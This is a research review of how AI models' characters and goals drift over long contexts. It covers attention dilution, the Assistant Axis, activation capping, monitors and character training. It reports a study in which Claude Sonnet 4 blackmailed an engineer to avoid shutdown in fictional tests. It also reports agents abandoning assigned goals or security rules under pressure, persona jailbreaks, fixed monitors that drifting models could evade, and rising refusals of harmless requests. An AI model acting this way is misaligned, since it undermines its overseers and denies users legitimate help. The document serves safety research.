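For the email experiment, researchers could build an inbox of 1,000 harmless messages and remove anything addressed to an AI. They would then put the same requests to fresh copies of the agent under six conditions:

| Condition | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Conversation without tools | The model's normal refusal rate |
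| Email tools visible, nothing read | The effect of the tools |
| Tools, and messages of meaningless text | The effect of length and of calling tools |
| Tools, and ordinary unrelated emails | The effect of real email |
| Tools, and harmless emails on the topic of the request | The effect of the topic |
| The unrelated emails pasted into the user's message, without tools | The effect of email without tools |

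Each harmful request would need a matching harmless one. For instance, the harmful request might be to write to the bank in the brother's name, and the harmless one to write to the brother explaining how to regain access to his own account. The on-topic emails could be the bank's real warnings about fraud. A second inbox, in which the owner turns most people down, would test for over-refusal.

The researchers would sort the results into refusals on grounds of harm, statements that the agent can't do the task, failed attempts and completed actions. They would also record anything the agent did before refusing. To detect a drop in refusals from 90% to 85%, they would need about 1,000 independent requests per condition, because with only 200, a drop that size could easily be due to chance.

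## Does the change keep growing as the context gets longer?

A test inbox of 1,000 emails is expensive to build and run, and 50 emails might work as well, depending on how the effect of reading changes with length. Similarly, a developer who has tested an assistant on 20 pages can use the result to predict the effect of 300 pages only if they know how the effect changes between those lengths.

Suppose an experimenter pauses the polemic after each fifth, or about 25,000 tokens, and measures how far the warmth of the model's advice has dropped. The table uses invented numbers to show three patterns the drop could follow.

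| Shape | 25,000 tokens | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Early jump that stays | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Settling at a level | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

A test on the whole book could hardly distinguish these three patterns. But if the user uploads a second polemic of the same length, the drop reaches 1.0 under steady growth and stays at about 0.5 under the other two. Opening a fresh session every few chapters would keep the drop small under steady growth, but after an early jump it would help only until the model had read a few more pages.

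### Attention dilution

The usual argument that the change keeps growing is based on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. For each new token, each of the network's attention heads gives every token so far a weight, and these weights add up to 1. A 2,000-token system prompt makes up 10% of a 20,000-token context but 1% of a 200,000-token one. If every token had the same weight, the prompt's share of attention would also fall to 1%, and the model might gradually stop following its instructions.

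However, the weights are not equal. If each token of the prompt had 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the prompt's share in the longer context would be (2,000 × 20) / (2,000 × 20 + 198,000), or about 17%. A share of attention is also not the same as a share of influence, since a little attention to the word "French" can determine the language of an entire reply.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for this dilution in Meta's Llama 2 models. Two copies of the 70-billion-weight version talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round, the researchers swapped in a test question and used a short program to check whether the reply still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, compliance fell significantly within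 eight rounds. The copies also began to follow their partner's instruction, which they could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the head weighted all tokens equally, that share would decline smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. The researchers offer an idealised mathematical explanation, in which the model's internal representations of its own text stay close to those of the prompt, and only other people's text moves the context away from it. If that is right, a book by someone else should dilute a system prompt much more than an equally long reply by the model.

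The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that attention and compliance fell together. To test whether lower attention causes lower compliance, they raised the system prompt's share of attention by replacing a share *s* with *s^k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Compliance improved, but the model scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation helped too. Falling attention therefore probably contributes to the drop in compliance, at least in models from 2023.

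But a default character comes from training and is stored in the weights, not in an instruction in the context, so it can't lose attention as the context grows. A long book might still outweigh it by supplying evidence for a different manner, but not because it dilutes the system prompt.

### A formula for all three shapes

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that drift settles because something pulls the model back. They measure the distance between the model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and the original goal. The distance, D, is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ. From one turn to the next, it changes as follows:

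*D(next turn) = D + g(D) + η − δ*

Here g(D) is the systematic change as a function of the current distance D, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. The fit to data uses a straight line, g(D) = a + b × D. The constant a is the push away from the reference model, and a negative b adds a pull back that gets stronger with distance.

The distance settles where the average change is zero. The noise averages out, which leaves a + b × D − δ = 0, so:

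*settling level = (a − δ) / (−b)*

With a = 2, b = −0.5 and no reminders, the distance settles at 2 / 0.5 = 4. If it starts at 0, it moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, because each turn multiplies the remaining gap by 1 + b, which is one half here. If a reminder with δ = 1 comes at every turn, the distance settles at (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 2 instead. A single reminder lowers the distance only temporarily, from 4 to 3, after which it climbs back through 3.5 and 3.75.

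This formula can produce all three shapes. If b = 0, the distance grows by a at every step. If b = −1, the distance reaches its final level in one step and stays there. If b is between −1 and 0, the distance approaches its final level gradually. The three rows of warmth scores above use b = 0, −1 and −0.5.

### Drift in short conversations

Dongre and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models and a Qwen 2 model on two tasks. In one, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three academic bullet points while the user pushed increasingly hard for a chattier style. In the other, it played a shop or airline customer with a specific goal. The distance fluctuated in both tasks but did not grow steadily. The table shows the averages for the customer task, with and without reminders at the fourth and seventh turns. A model judge scored how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile,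 from 1 to 5.

| Model | Distance, no reminders | Distance, reminders | Judge's score, no reminders | Judge's score, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders clearly helped, but the evidence for a pull back is weak. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, so they can't show what happens after a hundred. The fitted values of b are also ambiguous. If the distance at each turn were an independent random number around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and b would be near −1 even with no pull. Three of the six fitted values are within 0.05 of −1. Another is −2.44, which would make the distance swing back and forth more and more widely instead of settling. And although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent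 downward shift with reminders, the fitted level for Llama 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The evidence for an early jump is better. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals after 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history changed the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty. The shift was roughly twice as large on items where the model already wavered. A small influence could therefore change the model's answer about the loan to the brother if that decision is a close call.

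Temkit's result has three problems. The software could not classify 7% of the answers, and under the worst assumptions about those answers, the effect nearly disappears. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because Temkit defines a negative score as a move away from the prevailing verdict but interprets the negative average as a move towards it. Finally, the earlier verdicts appeared as the model's own answers, so they were examples of behaviour rather than documents.

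### Do models return to their default?

A default character would be an attractor if it pulled the model back after any disturbance. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. The researchers asked seven models to play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, in conversations of more than 100 rounds and up to 110,000 tokens. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions at each cut. They also ran the models with no assigned character for comparison.

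| Measure | How the role-playing models changed |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Declined, faster during ordinary requests |
| Personality traits | Moved away from the character's and towards the model's own |
| Quality on general instructions | Started below the default; approached it in interviews, but rose and then fell during ordinary requests |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Started below the default and rose towards it |
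| Refusals of harmless requests | Started above the default and rose further in interviews |

The wording of the replies changed too. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished role-playing replies from default ones had fallen by 41%. Larger models stayed in role better, but even the largest partly lost the character.

Eight very different characters all faded towards the model's default. This would happen if the default were an attractor, but a role is an instruction, and the same thing would happen if the model just followed that instruction less over time. The ordinary requests also called for ordinary assistant replies, and each reply became an example for the next. That could explain why roles faded faster in these conversations than in interviews.

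The default character also changed, as models with no role got worse at following general instructions late in the conversations about ordinary requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose, whereas they should have fallen if the default were an attractor.

A fair test would start with a model whose character had shifted from its default because of what it read. An experimenter could give the model the book, follow it with 100 ordinary tasks, and ask the loan question in copies of the session along the way. If the advice became warm again while the book was still in the context, that would be good evidence that the default character is an attractor.

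### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Researchers study goal drift by testing whether an agent keeps to a goal in its system prompt over a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage an investment fund with the goal of maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The agents also read news articles and emails from stakeholders in favour of the opposite goal. The drift score is how much the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the agent's goal falls under this pressure. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

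When the prompt stated the goal plainly, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the scores for both goals. In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a means to an end, then had to go back to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens.

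To test whether length itself caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases and barely grew with length. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own actions with random strings, and drift rose as the strings accumulated. An agent that copies random strings can't buy stocks, so this second test measures imitation more than a change of goal, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Still, the two tests suggest that the agent's apparent past actions matter more than how long ago it read its instructions.

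### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer agents, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. With profit as the goal, these agents resisted 30 steps of pressure almost perfectly. The researchers then gave each agent the history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and had it continue from there for ten steps. They also built a second simulation, in which the agent sets the order of the queue in an emergency room.

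| What the newer agent took over | Agents that consistently returned to the goal |
|---|---|
| Trading, after pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Trading, after a 16-step detour to the other goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Trading, after a 32-step detour | GPT-5.1 |
| Emergency room, after pressure | All except Qwen3-235B |
| Emergency room, after a detour | All except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning |

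Inherited drift was greater when the history contained the longer detour. However, some of this drift reflected unsold shares rather than a change of aim, because many agents invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had left them, which the score counts as drift.

These results matter when one model continues another's work, because the newer agents resisted direct argument but were still influenced by a bad example. They are weaker evidence about the effects of reading, since GPT-4o-mini's actions appeared in the context as the agent's own earlier turns. Liu and colleagues found that the same content has much less effect when it is presented as a document to consult.

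### A goal is not a character

An assigned goal is text that someone can quickly replace, and it may conflict with what the model values by default. In the emergency room scenario, the agent was told to put insured patients first, then pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that "drifted" from its assigned goal arguably showed better character than one that followed it.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found this pattern in software work. They gave three coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code contained arguments for breaking it. When the rule put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task was breaking it every time. When the rule put security first, GPT-5 mini mostly kept to it. Grok Code Fast 1, however,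 gave up a privacy rule when the comments contained arguments for more useful data.

Increasing goal drift can therefore mean that the default character is persisting, or even getting stronger as the instruction weakens. The comments were designed to pressure GPT-5 mini, so the rate at which it changed does not apply to an ordinary codebase.

### Why the curves disagree

The experiments on length, including those in earlier sections, found every one of the three shapes.

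| Experiment | What accumulated | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Conservative texts | Mostly growth, up to 80,000 tokens |
| Geng and colleagues | Progressive texts | Early change or none |
| Ding and colleagues | Coding sessions | Early jump, which compaction did not undo |
| Anil and colleagues | Examples of bad behaviour | Growth that slows, following a power law |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Padding | Refusals rose in one model and fell in another |
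| Temkit | Earlier verdicts | Early jump |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Conversation in an assigned role | Gradual return towards the default |

Some of the disagreement may come from where the measurements begin. Temkit's shortest history had five verdicts, so a change that grew between one verdict and five and then levelled off would look like a sudden jump. Some measures also have little room to move, since a model that hardly hedges to begin with can't hedge much less.

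Whether the change keeps growing also depends on the material. Each new example gives the model more evidence about how the assistant behaves, while the later chapters of a book may only repeat an outlook the model picked up from the first. Enough random tokens can stop a model from doing its task, even though they contain no outlook.

Padding can also create an effect of its own. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) tested an agent called Ada, whose context includes a description of its values and voice. As the context filled up, Ada's answers to different test questions seemed to grow more alike, but the padding was the same bureaucratic text repeated. With varied padding, Tanner found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. This is one agent, tested by the person who works with it, but the result is a good reason to distrust a length effect measured with repetitive filler.

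An experimenter could compare the model's advice after 1,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 tokens of the polemic with its advice after varied, unrelated text of equal length. Most of the curves above change fastest near the beginning, so the two shortest extracts, about two and twelve pages long, would probably be the most informative.

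## What changes inside the model?

If an experimenter pauses the polemic every few chapters to test the model, each pause requires collecting and scoring a new set of answers. If the model's weights are public, the experimenter can also record its internal activity. Refusals depend partly on a direction in that activity. If the default character also depends on a direction of its own, measuring the activity along that direction might reveal drift without a judge to score answers.

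### Finding a direction for character

*The Assistant Axis* looks for such a direction in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles to compare with the default character, including editor, jester and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A model judge marked whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the replies that didn't play it at all.

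They then averaged the activity at the network's middle layer over all the tokens of a role's replies to get a role vector, a long list of numbers that represents the model playing that role. Some roles had separate vectors for full and partial performances, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main way in which the roles differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, roles such as bard and ghost were towards one end of the first direction, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from that end, whereas on each of the next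 nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end.

The researchers therefore defined the axis directly, using the same subtraction that produces the refusal direction:

*Assistant Axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity in fully played roles*

A reply's position is its score along this axis, and a high score means that the model is close to its usual assistant state.

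Pushing a model's activity along the axis changes its behaviour, so the link between them is causal. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said it was a language model from Alibaba. When they pushed its activity away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Part of the axis seems to come from pre-training. The researchers pushed models without assistant training towards the assistant end of the axis and had them complete "My job is to". The models then described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and religious callings less often. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character that pre-training already made available.

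The axis captures only part of the model's activity during a reply. All the role directions together account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activity across ordinary chat replies, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the single correct direction for the assistant.

### Which conversations moved the models?

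The researchers had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind for up to 15 turns. When helping with coding and writing, the models moved slightly but stayed within their usual assistant range. They moved much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

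Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. The models moved away from it when users described emotional distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed the models about their own workings and experiences.

The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position depended mainly on what the user had just said. If that also holds after the model reads a long document, the question about the brother would affect its position more than the 300 pages before it. But these conversations contained no long documents, and a user's latest message often reflects what was said earlier.

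The question alone could also shift the model, because a user who is upset about the brother sounds more like someone in the therapy conversations than like someone asking for code.

One conversation gives some evidence that models return to their default character. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it began giving unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant range, although the original instruction was still in the context. It then refused the next harmful request in half the attempts. The researchers see this as a sign that the default character is an attractor. But, as with the roles that faded in longer conversations, Qwen may have been following the example of its own ordinary replies.

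### Does position predict harmful answers?

To test this, the researchers opened conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the second turn. Across 2,750 openings, each paired with 440 harmful questions, the model's position in the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second.

Squaring those figures shows that position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Far from that end, how often they did so depended on the role. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

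Position therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but doesn't identify its new one. If the model's position dropped after it read the polemic, the experimenter would still have to read its answers to learn whether it had become scornful or merely poetic.

### Activation capping

The researchers also used the axis to hold models in place. Activation capping sets a lower limit on the model's position and corrects the activity whenever it falls below that limit:

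*h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)*

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, h · v is the position and τ is the limit. Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 5 and h = (1, 3). The position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 below the limit. The formula adds 2 × v, which changes h to (2.2, 4.6) and raises the position to 5. If the position had been 6, the minimum would have been zero and the formula would have left h unchanged.

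Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona and with four ability tests covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. According to the paper, harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no loss on the ability tests. Anthropic's web summary of the same work gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

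Even the larger reduction would leave many harmful answers. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would lower the success rate to about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same tests they report results on, so capping may do slightly worse on new tests.

The limit is close to the assistant's average position, so capping probably also changes many ordinary replies a little. The ability tests did not cover creative writing, where these changes could matter. For example, a user who wanted the summary in the polemicist's voice might get a milder version.

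Capping would also miss some kinds of drift because it restricts movement along only one direction. For example, a model could change its opinion of rent control without becoming any less like an assistant.

### Directions for single traits

An experimenter who wants to know whether the polemic made the model colder needs a direction for warmth. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives the formula, which is again a subtraction of averages:

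*persona vector = average activity when showing the trait − average activity when suppressing it*

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built such vectors for a small Llama model. For empathy, they wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. They combined each prompt with 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, to get 400 replies. Another model rated the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100, and they kept only the replies that matched their prompt. They then averaged the Llama model's activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other.

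Karny and colleagues used these vectors to predict how a chatbot would behave before it had written anything. They took the activity at the last token of its system prompt and calculated its score along each vector. In a drift test, the equivalent would be the last token before the model starts its answer about the brother. Checking the model this way would take little compute, even at hundreds of points in a book.

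The method is only useful if the early score predicts the reply. In a user study, people who had designed chatbots misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but their answers were judged against the internal score itself, so this doesn't show that the score predicts behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* is more informative because it compares a position in one reply with behaviour in the next, and it found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. These suggest that the score could give a moderately useful warning, although a vector for the specific trait might do better. Both studies used system prompts to set the character, and a document might affect the score differently.

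In Bigelow and colleagues' formula for how examples of behaviour in the context affect a model, steering (pushing the activity along a direction) changes the starting belief, b. If steering lowered b from −4 to −6 in the earlier invented example, the model would reach even odds of playing the other character after 36 examples instead of 16. In this account, a constant push delays the change but doesn't prevent it. A cap might work better because its correction grows as the model moves further from its default character, but it limits activity along only one direction.

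A trait may also have no single correct vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so different vectors can fit the same behaviour.

### When a direction changes its meaning

All these methods assume that a direction means the same thing at the end of a long context as at the beginning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for factuality, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

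They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both the true and the false answer, and found a direction that separated the two. They then measured how well it did so:

*margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer, added up over all questions*

If a true answer scores 3 and a false one −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the false answers now look more factual than the true ones along this direction.

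In a warm-up test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and asked it to answer every question wrongly. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative, so the direction had been tracking the expected answer more than the truth. Lampinen and colleagues then found a new direction that stayed accurate on opposite day.

The new direction also reversed during ordinary conversation. The researchers replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general science facts stayed roughly the same. The share of questions the model answered correctly changed in a similar way.

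| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The reversal probably reflects the role the model was playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

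Stories had much less effect. In this test, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name, but still far less than after the conversations.

That is mildly reassuring about documents, particularly because the stories appeared in the model's own turn, and Liu and colleagues found that text there influences the model more than text in a document does. But there were only two stories, both plainly fiction, whereas the polemic's author is sincere and the book is probably much longer than either story.

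### What this means for a fixed monitor

A developer might fit a monitor once, on short conversations, and set it to raise an alarm whenever a model's score along a direction passes a threshold. If what the direction represents has changed by page 300, the monitor could miss a change in character or raise a false alarm. Testing it with general knowledge questions would not reveal the problem, because their scores along the direction stay stable.

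Interventions have the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues found that, in some conversations, pushing the model along a direction had opposite effects at different points. A correction that makes a model more assistant-like on page 1 could therefore have a different effect on page 300.

The experiments covered factuality and ethics in a small number of conversations, so they do not show that the Assistant Axis reverses. The largest reversals came from extreme conversations. The smallest Gemma model tested changed very little, while larger ones changed more.

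Some monitors also work well on long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe trained on long inputs had an error rate of 2.38%. A better design trained only on short inputs had nearly the same error rate, 2.53%, and avoided training on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much. Measuring these error rates required long test cases with known answers. A monitor for character needs the same kind of check, against human ratings of answers the model gives after reading a long document.

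### Why coding looks stable in one study and not in another

In *The Assistant Axis*, models stayed in the assistant range during coding conversations, but Ding and colleagues found that many models hedged less after real coding sessions. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | *The Assistant Axis* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Simulated chats of up to 15 turns | Extracts from real work sessions |
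| What they measured | Internal activity during coding help | Hedging in answers about the model itself |
| Comparison | The usual range for an assistant | Meaningless text of the same length |
| Qwen 3 32B | Stayed in the range | Hedged less, by 0.47 points out of 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Stayed in the range | No clear change |

Length probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because some models in the second study changed within the first few steps of a session. The choice of models can't fully explain it either, since the studies agree about Llama but not about Qwen, which hedged less in all 57 sessions.

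The studies differ most in what they measured. In the first study, the user kept asking for help with code, and such requests tend to hold a model near the assistant end. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself, which is closer to the kind of message that moves it away from that end. They asked the same questions after meaningless text, so the questions alone can't have caused the gap. But the session may have changed how the model answers questions about itself without affecting how it answers coding questions.

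The axis and the hedging scale also define an assistant differently. A model that names Python as its favourite language may score lower on the hedging scale and still be nowhere near characters such as ghosts and bards at the far end of the axis.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the two measures were linked in Qwen. The session had lowered Qwen's position on the axis compared with an empty context, so they pushed its activity back towards the assistant end at one middle layer. The position recovered as they pushed harder, but the hedging score fell by 0.24 points.

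This suggests that movement along the axis did not cause the loss of hedging, but the evidence is weak. They tested only four steering strengths, including zero, and with four points a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. They also didn't check whether the steered answers were still fluent. Steering at one layer may have been too little, since capping needed several layers. In *The Assistant Axis*, however, steering at one layer was enough to change how readily models took on roles.

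A better test would measure Qwen's position and its hedging in the same replies, after both real sessions and filler. If Qwen hedged less while its position stayed in the assistant range, both studies would be right about coding.

### Following a direction through a book

None of these studies tracked a model's position along a direction as it read a long document. The closest evidence is the small shift after two stories and one model's lower position after part of a coding session.

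An experimenter could have the model read extracts of the polemic of different lengths and test its advice after each one, while also recording each reply's position on the Assistant Axis and its warmth score.

The experimenter has to measure activity during the model's reply, or at the last token before it. A model has to represent the scorn in a sentence to understand it, so activity recorded during reading could reflect the author's character instead of the model's. The experimenter would also need to rebuild the warmth vector at each document length, using warm and cold answers written after the same pages. If the new vector pointed in a different direction from the one built in an empty context, a change in the original score could reflect a change in how the model represents warmth rather than in how warm it is.

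## Can training make the character hold?

Measuring a model's internal activity may show when it drifts but doesn't stop the drift. Activation capping and short reminders can correct a model while someone is using it. Training changes the weights, so its protection would be present in every session without extra text or software. But researchers developed most of the methods below for other problems, such as jailbreaks, and tested only one on long documents.

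### Training a model on a written character

AI companies train the character of their assistants but publish few details of how they do it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the process. They gave 11 characters to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters included a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice.

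For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's constitution, for instance, says that it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its main loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

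*loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the preferred reply − gain of the rejected reply))*

A reply's gain is how much its log-probability has risen since training began, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers set β to 0.1. At the start both gains are zero, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply's log-probability rises by 15 and the rejected one's falls by 5, the difference in gains is 20. Multiplying by β gives 2, so σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

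In the last stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the model wrote its own training data. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about itself, one of which asked for a long biography in the style of Wikipedia. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. They then trained the model on these 12,000 texts, aiming to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave out.

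Because models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable, Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences. They offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and a judge decided which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices, they gave each trait an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A player rated 200 points above another is expected to win about 76% of the time.

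The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also ranked traits opposed to a constitution lower after training, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. A drift study could use the same rankings to check whether "scornful" or "blunt" rises after the model reads the polemic.

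### More than an act?

A system prompt can also make a model play a character, as can steering its internal activity. To compare these methods with training, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts and used a classifier to predict which of the 11 characters had written each reply. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the character much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained characters were the easiest to recognise.

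Another of their tests is more like drift. The original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The trained model's context therefore contained an out-of-character reply presented as its own. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the trained character in the second reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
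|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference training and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection clearly helped the character hold after a single reply in another manner, but the test doesn't show whether it would hold after a hundred. In Anil and colleagues' terms, the test measures the starting point of the curve and not its slope. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope only by training on long runs of examples.

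The other benefits are less certain. GLM 4.5 Air judged the trained models' replies more coherent than steered ones 78% to 94% of the time, but it had also written the preferred replies used in training. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. They also report almost no loss of ability except with the malicious character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are about four standard errors, so a kinder character may have made Qwen less accurate.

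These experiments gave models new characters, but the aim here is to protect the character a model already has. A developer could write a constitution for that character and use the same process, then test the model after it has read a book instead of after a single reply.

### What carries over to new situations

No developer can train a model on every book it might read, so the training has to work on books the model has never seen. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied how training carries over to new situations, using fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds emails it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. The table shows how different training data changed that rate.

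| Data used for further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | Close to zero |

The advice data resembled the test least, because it contained only chats in which the user faced the dilemma. It still worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and it did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training directly on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the matching test but not on separate audits.

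Anthropic saw the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on such dilemmas. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a model trained on polemics about cars could pass a test with another polemic about cars and still drift after reading a novel.

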